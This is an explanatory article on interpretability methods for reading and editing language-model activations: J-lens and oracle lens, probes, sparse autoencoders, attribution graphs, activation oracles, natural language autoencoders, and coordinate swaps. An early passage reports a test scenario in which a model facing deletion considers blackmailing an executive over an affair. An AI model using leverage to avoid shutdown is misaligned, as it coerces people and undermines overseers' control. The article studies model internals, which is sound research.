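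To read a new activation, the researchers sample a set of phrases from the oracle, often ten phrases of four tokens each. The reconstructor turns the phrases into vectors, and a final fit finds each vector's weight. On transcripts kept out of training, the phrases explained on average 31% of the whitened variance in activations from the assistant's turns. Whitening makes every direction count equally, so a few highly variable directions can't dominate the score. This figure isn't comparable with the share of variance that J-lens vectors explained in Sonnet 4.5, because that share was measured on unwhitened activations from a different model.

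A phrase can express more than a list of tokens. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, an AI system that is about to be wiped learns of an executive's affair. At one point the J-lens gives "black" and "ext", which a reader has to recognize as the beginnings of "blackmail" and probably "extortion", while the template lens gives "blackmail". At the sign-off of an email in the same scenario, the oracle lens gives "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". On faulty code, it gives a description of the bug, "delete keys while iterating", and the start of the error message the bug would cause.

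Such phrases seem to show how concepts are related, which a J-lens readout can't do. But the oracle is a language model, so it produces connected phrases whether or not the activation contains the connection. "Delete keys while iterating" might get its reward because the activation contains deletion, keys and loops separately. One could test this by checking whether phrases that relate the same words differently fit the activation worse.

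Gurnee and colleagues also found that the phrases resemble the upcoming text at most positions, but often read like comments on the situation at punctuation, line breaks and other separators. At the timestamp of the email announcing the wipe, for example, the oracle lens gives "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The reward doesn't treat separators differently, so the difference probably comes from the activations. The evidence so far is mainly chosen examples, and for two of the nine published prompts the researchers show the best-fitting of five attempts.

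Natural language autoencoders also describe activations in words, but their two models are trained together, which can lead both to rely on invented details. The oracle lens freezes the reconstructor before reinforcement learning begins and limits reconstructions to weighted sums of its vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect its descriptions to contain fewer invented details, though its reconstructions are also much less accurate. It takes much more compute than the J-lens or the template lens because each model studied needs its own pair of fine-tuned helper models.

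## Other ways to find a concept: probes, learned dictionaries and generated descriptions

The J-lens and its refinements describe an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Before the J-lens, researchers could already find concepts by testing for one they had chosen in advance, learning a dictionary of directions from the activations, or training a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Some of these methods pick up information that the J-lens misses, as the probe for past tense did.

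### Probes

The simplest kind of probe is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on texts that involve a concept and on texts that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction whose inner product with a new activation gives a score for the concept. A trained linear classifier also uses a direction, but training adjusts that direction until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

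These methods can give different directions for the same data. In the earlier example, the direction for "spider" was (1, 0) and the direction for "web" was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose texts about spiders contain one more unit of "spider" than other texts, and the amount of "web" varies but has the same average in both groups. The difference of means is then (1, 0), the direction in which the model writes "spider". A good classifier has to ignore "web", so its direction is close to a multiple of (1, −0.75), which reads "spider" correctly. But if texts about spiders also contain one more unit of "web" on average, the difference of means becomes (1.6, 0.8), which partly detects webs.

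To avoid such mixtures, Gurnee and colleagues varied the prompts they used to build probes for hidden steps. For a concept such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the hidden concepts in the set. For other experiments, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. J-lens vectors account for only a small part of these probe directions, so researchers can split a probe into that part and the remainder and edit each separately.

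Reading a concept with a probe takes little compute, only one inner product per activation. But someone has to think of the concept first and collect enough examples of it to train the probe. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as happened with phrase boundaries in BERT.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list of concepts. Its input is a large collection of activations from general text, and it learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions:

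*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

An encoder computes the weights *f*, which can't be negative and are mostly zero. The decoder contains the directions *d*, called features, and a constant *b*. In a common version, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. The weighted sum of features resembles the sparse decomposition into J-lens vectors, but those vectors are fixed and already have names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that SAE features are labeled only later, by inspection.

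Usually a person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which the feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead describes a language model fine-tuned to write the label from the feature's direction alone.

The penalty that keeps the weights sparse can also distort the features. Suppose a model represents a spider as one unit along an "animal" direction plus one unit along a perpendicular direction specific to spiders. Two separate features would each need a weight of 1, for a total of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between them can produce the same activation with a weight of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the single feature, and the "animal" feature stays inactive on spiders. Because of this effect, called absorption, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent a spider as an animal.

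*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists absorption among several known problems. A feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and SAEs trained in identical ways can learn different features. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two dictionaries that perform similarly do not necessarily contain the same features. An SAE feature clearly labeled "spider" is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the model itself uses that exact unit.

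SAEs are still useful for surveying what activations contain. To find which features align with the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to each feature's direction and measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores. For one feature with a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features, the J-lens gave the word "limit" in several forms and languages. The feature was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write "limit".

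Features that mainly trigger the next token also have high kurtosis, so Gurnee and colleagues excluded any whose top ten lens tokens included the actual next token more than 10% of the time. The share of features that passed a kurtosis threshold rose at the start of the workspace layers and peaked at about 15%. Those features activated more strongly than average and, at least in the later workspace layers, less often.

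The syntax and bookkeeping features that failed the test include one that tracks the loop variable in code that counts down (kurtosis 0.3) and one that marks section headings in academic papers. Their top J-lens tokens are unrelated to these roles. The 15% figure depends on the threshold and on the SAE, which may combine J-space and other content in one feature.

### Transcoders and the Dallas prompt

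An SAE lists the features in an activation but doesn't show how one leads to another. A transcoder comes closer to this by imitating an MLP block. It takes the block's input and predicts its output through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, use such transcoders to trace a model's computation on a single prompt:

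1. Replace the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder.
2. Add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output as an error term, and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The substitute now gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
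4. Remove the minor contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Dallas that activated a group for Texas. Features for the word or idea "capital" activated another group that pushes the model to name a capital. That group and the Texas group together activated features that promote "Austin".

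The "capital" group had several members with slightly different meanings. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, four responded most strongly to the exact word, while another responded to words for "capital" in several languages. The researchers treated them as one step because they seemed to do the same job on this prompt. The graph also included a shortcut that reached "Austin" without going through Texas, so two-step reasoning and a memorized association can operate together.

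A graph describes the substitute, which may differ from the real model. To check it, Lindsey and colleagues edited the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They first inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
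- Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital, and those for "Austin", but left Texas largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

They then replaced Texas with California. They found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes they had to activate the new features more strongly. The California result is hard to explain if the model only used the shortcut, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". An edit can also change the operation instead of the place. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* recounts that replacing the representation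 of "antonym" with "synonym" made the model complete "the opposite of small is" with "little".

The edits held activations at their new values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on earlier features match the graph. Those matches are uninformative, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to match.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are successes. It takes the attention patterns from the original run and doesn't explain why the model attended to those positions, which is a major gap. The error terms have no interpretation either. The transcoder may also lack the right feature. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for the planned rhyme were active at the line break in only about half of the poems. In the other poems, the model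 may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

### Activation oracles

A language model can also interpret activations directly. Patchscopes, the method that recovered John Lennon in a two-hop question, does this without training, but an ordinary model is not very good at interpreting activations it receives as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle receives one or more activations, their layer number, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It answers in words.

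The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation *v*. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the residual stream *h* at that token to

*h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. The added vector points along *v* but has the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers arrive on the same scale.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activations. Only the last kind needs no labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

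They tested one oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's activations. Across four such tests, the oracles did at least as well as every earlier method that used activations, though a method that used only prompts did better in one test.

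An oracle may still get a correct answer from the surrounding text by reconstructing that text from the activations, which is called text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people and then gave them only a name, for example "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for three open models named facts such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions, but the oracles' low scores are hard to interpret because the facts may not be clearly present in the activations. Even linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

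Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers can be vague. It proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and text written by the model under study. Even with these changes, the method has a basic weakness because a question suggests possible answers. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible reply without reading much from the activation.

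### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations without asking questions about them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both initially copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a reconstruction *ĥ* of the activation. Training minimizes the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right.

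Starting directly from copies leads to nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that allowed a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned to recover activations from them more accurately. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

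A description can score well on reconstruction without being readable or true. In principle the two models could develop a private code, so the training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial writing style. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points, or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning. The descriptions' plausible style is weaker evidence, because they imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking.

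In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions recovered known information more often as training went on, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% in one classification test with Opus 4.6. A language model given only the original text would probably have done well on all these tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more demanding comparison using Qwen3-8B. One task was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The researchers asked the question in 32 ways, and in almost every case Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the essay.

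There is also evidence against text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports applying verbalizers trained only on the original models to versions fine-tuned to hint at secret words. Three versions of the same model, each with its own secret word, received the same prompt, but the descriptions differed, which text inversion can't explain. Verbalizers generally seem to transfer well to lightly fine-tuned models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction became noticeably worse for only the largest of their four models. When they combined activations as in the "king" and "queen" example, the descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely the subtracted one.

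The reconstructor also lets researchers edit an activation by editing its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words such as "carrots", and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation worked about half the time. The most common endings were then "mouse" and "house", though some of the lines were odd. This supports the part of the description about the planned ending, but not every other detail.

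Many details in the NLA's descriptions are wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA claimed that it mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Such mistakes can survive training because a wrong title from the right period may still let the reconstructor produce nearly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims against the source texts. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

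These checks apply only to claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Readers have no similar record for checking claims about what the model is thinking, and the verbalizer might draw conclusions that the model never reached. NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token text would mean generating about five million tokens.

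### Comparison with the J-lens

| Method | What researchers supply | What they get | Main cost | Connection to the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | General text | A ranked list of single tokens | Many backward passes, once per model | Measures average effects on later output |
| Probe | Labeled examples of one concept | A score for that concept | Collecting the examples | Correlation only, unless they edit |
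| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from general text | A few active features that need labels | Training and labeling a large dictionary | Correlation only, unless they edit |
| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder and a prompt | A diagram of how features interact | Training the transcoder and analyzing each graph | Causal within the substitute, so it needs checks in the real model |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers for training, then a new question | An answer in words | Fine-tuning a model | Uncertain, because the oracle can guess |
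| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and sample descriptions | A paragraph | Training two models and writing long descriptions | Uncertain, but editing the description can test it |

The J-lens needs less supervision than a probe or an oracle, and it takes less compute than training a large dictionary or an NLA. Its vectors are also already named. But it gives only isolated words, whereas an NLA's descriptions can include how concepts are related, and an attribution graph can show which features led to which.

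SAEs and NLAs are trained to reproduce the activation, so they benefit most from capturing information that accounts for much of its variance. J-lens vectors account for so little of that variance that a description explaining 70% of it could, in principle, leave out the J-space. The rabbit example shows that NLAs do pick up unstated concepts, but a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tries to correct this imbalance. It uses Jacobians to find the directions that most affect later layers, then adjusts the activations accordingly before training an SAE. It also cites a benchmark in which ordinary SAE features were not consistently better than other representations at locating the variables behind a model's behavior.

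The J-lens is built from effects on the output, which gives it a better causal basis than a probe or an SAE. But those effects are averages, so researchers still have to edit "spider" in the activations to learn whether the answer 8 depends on it.

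## Editing a concept and testing that the edit works as claimed

To find out whether a model uses "spider" to reach the answer 8, researchers change the amount of "spider" in its activations and let the model finish running. If they replace "spider" with "ant", the answer should change to 6 rather than just any other answer, because any large disturbance can change a model's output. Even if the answer is 6, the edit might have inserted "6" directly, or many other directions associated with spiders might have worked just as well.

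### Steering

The simplest edit is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the concept and a negative *α* weakens it. The researcher also chooses the layers and token positions at which to add the vector.

Moving *h* along a word's J-lens vector raises that word's lens score faster than moving it in any other direction. But the best direction for reading a concept from *h* may not be the best for writing it into *h*, so we need experiments to test whether J-lens vectors also work for writing.

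Edits usually work as claimed, at least for making a model say a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports steering 19 language models toward each of 300 words, about halfway through the layers, and comparing the scores of 1,500 candidate words. In 18 of the models, the chosen word scored highest in 92–100% of cases. In the other, Qwen3-8B, it scored highest in only 52% of cases, but this rose to 98.7% when the steering was applied 73% of the way through the layers.

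Steering with one word's vector also affects other words. If the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "web" have length one and an inner product of 0.6, adding one unit of "spider" raises the lens score for "web" by 0.6. In the same 19 models, these inner products predicted the side effects fairly well. Their correlation with the measured changes in the other words' probabilities averaged 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled.

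Steering an activation toward "ant" doesn't remove "spider", so both concepts can affect the model's output. Replacing one concept with another requires removing the first as well as adding the second.

### The coordinate swap

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues do this by exchanging the amounts of the two concepts. They put the J-lens vectors for the old concept, *v*ₛ, and the new one, *v*ₜ, side by side as the columns of a matrix *V*. The amounts, called coordinates, are

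*c* = *V*⁺*h*

where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, equal to (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ when the two vectors aren't parallel. It gives the two numbers for which *c*ₛ*v*ₛ + *c*ₜ*v*ₜ comes as close as possible to *h*. If σ stands for exchanging the two numbers, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*).

Suppose *v*ₛ = (1, 0, 0), *v*ₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (2.6, 0.8, 5), where the third entry represents everything else in the activation. The coordinates are *c* = (2, 1), because two units of *v*ₛ and one of *v*ₜ add up to (2.6, 0.8, 0). Exchanging them gives (1, 2), and the edited activation is *h*′ = (2.2, 1.6, 5). The 5 stays the same because the edit doesn't change anything perpendicular to both vectors.

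The coordinate of the old concept is 2, but its inner product with *h* is 2.6, because the new concept's vector overlaps with it and contributes the other 0.6. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses a simpler swap without this correction. It subtracts the inner product along the old concept's vector and adds the same amount, or a multiple of it, along the new one. In the example, adding the same amount would give (1.56, 2.88, 5), which contains −0.6 units of the old concept and 3.6 of the new one. The two swaps can therefore differ a good deal in strength.

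The formula for the coordinate swap simplifies to

*h*′ − *h* = (*c*ₛ − *c*ₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v*ₛ).

The size of the edit thus depends on how much more of the old concept than the new one the activation contains. If it contains equal amounts, the swap does nothing. If the model represents the old concept mostly along some other direction, *c*ₛ is small and so is the edit. Researchers sometimes use a double-strength swap, which doubles the change and, in the example, would take the coordinates from (2, 1) to (0, 3).

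In most experiments, Gurnee and colleagues edit every token position and keep the new coordinates in place over a range of layers. Swapping the coordinates again at each layer would not work, because the second swap would undo the first.

### Swaps of hidden steps

In the spider prompt, replacing "spider" with "ant" in Sonnet 4.5's activations changes its answer from 8 to 6. Neither animal is in the prompt or the answer, so the edit changes only the hidden step, and the model still looks up a number of legs.

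A swap can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" makes the line end in "morning light". The edit also changes the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned word affects the words that lead up to it.

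In another prompt, the question and answer are in Chinese, but the edit uses vectors for English words. The model has to give the opposite of 小 ("small") and answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). Wendler and colleagues had found English words in the middle layers with the logit lens, but reading them couldn't show whether the model used them. The swap indicates that the model used the English concept for this prompt, since changing it changed the Chinese answer.

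The hidden step can also be a decision. The researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch and to reply with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both strategies appeared by name in both prompts, so the readout reflected the one the model had selected. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed the choice in both directions.

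Gurnee and colleagues tested such edits on 50 two-hop questions with known intermediates, replacing each intermediate with a random concept from the same category. A swap counted as successful if the answer for the new concept became the model's top output. This happened in 54% of cases with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a difference of only eight questions. As with other edits, a failed swap doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept.

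### One swap for sixteen questions

If the vector for "France" represents France, replacing it should change the answer to any question about the country. The researchers replaced it with the vector for "China" in prompts that asked for France's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers changed to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Because the prompts name France, this experiment tests how generally the edit works, not whether it can change an unstated intermediate step.

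Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that a single edit could not have changed more than one of the answers if capitals, languages, continents and currencies each relied on their own copy of "France". That is a little too strong, because several copies could overlap with the same J-lens vector. But the experiment does show that the same edit can produce the right new answer to each question.

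The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category. Each category had four items, which gave 12 possible swaps per question and 192 in total. At normal strength, 76 of the 192 swaps produced the answer for the new item, and at double strength 101 did. Success at normal strength varied widely by category. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Months did better than animals.

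When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item and ranked the new item's answer lower among its predictions. This suggests that the edit was in the right direction but too weak, which fits the better results at double strength.

Edits also failed most often where the original concept had been weakly present beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues measured the concept's presence by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and its J-lens vector in the unedited run, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The swap formula partly explains the pattern, since a small coordinate for the old concept leads to a small edit, but it doesn't explain why the coordinate is small. The model may handle small numbers without using the J-space, or it may represent them there along directions that differ from the vectors for the number words.

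### Thoughts that the model reports

Another set of experiments tests whether J-lens vectors influence what a model says it is thinking. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout, and the model said "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model said "Rugby". They ran the same experiment with 14 categories, using only replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swaps reliably moved these replacements toward the top of the ranking.

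This is weaker evidence about reasoning than the spider swap, because the edited word is also the answer. A J-lens vector, by definition, tends to make the model say its word, so we would expect some effect.

In the next experiment, many tokens separate the edit from the answer. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it detected. They had noticed that, without any edit, if they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely report was "elephant". "Elephant" was also a top J-lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the question. This suggested that the report depended partly on what the J-space contained while the model read the question.

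In one test, the model was steered with a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. In most trials, its reply then named the injected concept. The word "lightning" appeared where the reply had to name the thought, but not earlier, so the vector didn't just make the word more likely everywhere.

### Does the edit insert the answer?

The J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", since the two often occur together and averaging over texts doesn't remove every association. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also replace some "8" with "6", so the answer could change even if the model never used the animal to look up the number of legs.

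Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing swaps of the intermediate concepts with direct swaps of the answers over different ranges of layers. If the spider swap worked only because it contained some of the answer, both edits should start to work at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. So in some layers, replacing "spider" works but replacing "8" does not yet.

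This also counts against the possibility that the model handles both parts of the question in parallel. It might, for example, combine a general direction for things related to China with one for capital cities and reach "Beijing" without first identifying the country. If so, there would be no obvious reason for edits to the country to work so much earlier than edits to the capital. But the 17 points are a median, so the model may still handle some prompts this way.

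### Would any direction for the concept do?

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but a direction found another way might work equally well. To test this, the researchers built directions for the same concepts without the J-lens and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately.

The experiments on reported thoughts used the directions from the "Tell me about" prompts described earlier. The J-space part of each direction used 16 J-lens vectors and accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance. The experiments on two-hop questions used the probes for hidden steps. The J-space part of each probe used 25 vectors and typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

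The remainder might also change the answer indirectly, if later layers use it to write "China" back into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates, holding them at their values from the unedited run at every position and layer.

| What the researchers swapped | Reported thought: new item among top five outputs | Two-hop question: new answer is top output |
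|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

On the 90 two-hop questions, the J-space part was as effective as the J-lens vectors and about twice as effective as the much larger remainder. The clamp removed most of the remainder's effect. Similarly, when thoughts were injected, the J-space part led to correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did, while the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

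In the reported-thought experiments, the researchers scaled all edits to the same size. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole direction, and the scaling strengthened it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect at equal length, not how much each contributes at its natural size.

The clamp stops the new concept from entering the J-space, but it also keeps the old one there. If the remainder now indicates France while the J-space still indicates China, the model has conflicting information, and the 6% shows that its answer rarely follows the remainder. Holding about 25 coordinates fixed in every layer might also weaken other edits. One could test this by clamping the same number of unrelated coordinates and checking whether the J-space part of the edit still works.

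### Directions from the other lenses

The logit lens and the tuned lens also assign a direction to each token, so researchers can use them for the same edits. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along either alternative in all three Claude models. They also removed each lens's direction for the hidden concept and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction had roughly twice the effect of removing either of the others. Removing many J-lens directions at once instead tests what the model can still do without them.

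Whether the J-lens or the logit lens gives the better direction depends on the edit. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two in Gemma 3 4B on prompts asking for the capital of a given country. The J-lens direction was far better for changing "France" to "Japan" at the country's own position. At layer 20, this swap made the model output the new country's capital in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction and at most 1% for a random edit of the same size. The logit lens direction was better for making the model output "Tokyo" by editing only the last position. It worked for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onward, while the J-lens direction reached that level only at layer 28.

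The difference makes sense if the J-lens direction is mainly an input for later processing. At the last position, the logit lens direction can pass through the residual stream to the output almost unchanged. The J-lens vector needs later layers to turn it into the word, and part of its effect comes through later positions, which don't exist in this case. J-lens vectors did work at middle depths in the 19-model steering test, but those edits covered nearly the whole text.

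Zahedi and colleagues also show that the position of an edit matters. Gemma completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6, and at the last word, "is", from layer 23. Across 40 pairs of US cities, swapping the state at the city's name produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while the same swap at the last word produced it at most 8% of the time. In the Dallas example, swapping Texas for California at the last word made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

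"Texas" can therefore be readable at two positions while the model looks up the capital from only one of them. An edit at every position, like the one that turned 8 into 6, can't show where the model used the concept. The layer matters too, because from about layer 25 the last position already has the information it needs from "Dallas", and even replacing the whole activation at "Dallas" no longer changes the answer.

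Swaps also failed when the J-lens couldn't read a word at the word's own position. In prompts asking for antonyms, swapping along J-lens directions worked for one pair out of 100. Copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new word worked 80% of the time, so the activation did contain the information, but not along the J-lens vector. Zahedi and colleagues found that the lens was worse at reading words with many meanings, which is plausible for a method that averages over contexts. They suggest checking that the J-lens shows a word before swapping along its vector.

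Calculating the direction separately for each prompt might avoid this problem. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of a word's score with respect to the current activation, and reports larger average effects than the J-lens swap on several open models. However, it edits one layer at a time and averages the effects over all layers, including those where J-lens swaps aren't expected to work. Its edit is also designed to make the model say a word, so it is less suited to showing that the model reasons with the concept.

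### A full case: (4 + 17) × 2 + 7

A multi-step calculation allows a stricter test because each replacement value implies a specific new answer. Gurnee and colleagues studied the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", for which the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49.

The researchers first read the intermediate values in Opus 4.5 at the last token. None of the three numbers (21, 42 and 49) appeared in the J-space in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rose through the rankings together, which alone would be little evidence of the order of the steps. But 21 reached the top at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers looked at 25 evenly spaced layers, so eight points is a gap of just two measurements.

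They then checked this order with an edit that doesn't use the J-lens. To replace 21 with another value, say 30, they averaged the activations over many prompts in which the sum in parentheses was 30, and separately over many in which it was 21. They subtracted the second average from the first and added the result to the residual stream at a single layer. If the model then used 30 in the rest of the calculation, it should answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. For each layer, they compared the score of the answer implied by the new value with that of the original answer, 49.

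Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% of the depth. At earlier layers, the model has presumably not finished computing the sum, so the averages contain little of the value to replace, and at later layers it has already used the sum for the next step. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. Each number first reaches the top of the J-lens readout at these same depths. This agreement is good evidence that the readout reflects the model's actual steps, because the second method doesn't use the J-lens.

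To see how the steps connect, the researchers drew an attribution graph for the same prompt on Sonnet 4.5. Its nodes are the J-lens vectors that the sparse decomposition selects at each layer and position, rather than the transcoder features used in the earlier graphs. J-lens vectors need no training and already have names. A remainder node at each position holds whatever they leave unexplained. Backpropagation from one layer to the previous one gives the strength of each connection.

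The numbers 21, 42 and 49 all appear as nodes at the last token, in that order. The node for 42 receives input from the node for 21 and from a node named "doubled". The model seems to have combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. The sign has a node named "mult", but the 2 has none and contributes only through the remainder at its position.

The connection from "doubled" to 42 is fairly weak in the graph, so the graph alone wouldn't be convincing. The researchers tested it and the other nodes with coordinate swaps at every position in the upper half of the layers:

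| Swap | Implied calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 4 or 17 to another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |
| 7 to another number | A different last step | The implied answer gains probability, but 49 stays on top |

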